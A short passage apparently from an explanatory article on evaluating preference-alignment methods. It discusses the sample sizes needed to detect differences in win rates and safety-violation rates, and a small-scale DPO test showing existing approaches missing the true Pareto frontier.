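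The number of prompts matters too. A researcher needs about 3,700 judgements per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between win rates near 30%. UPO's evaluation had 512 per model, or 2,560 in total. Detecting a fall in violations from 36% to 28% takes about 530 risky prompts, roughly ten times as many as the riskiest tenth contained. Comparing methods prompt by prompt can reduce both requirements, because some prompts are hard for every model.

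It also helps to run the method on a problem small enough to have a known answer. Agnihotri and colleagues did this before testing on language models. They trained small policies with DPO on four preference datasets, each representing a different way of handling two goals, and found that the existing approaches consistently missed the true Pareto frontier.
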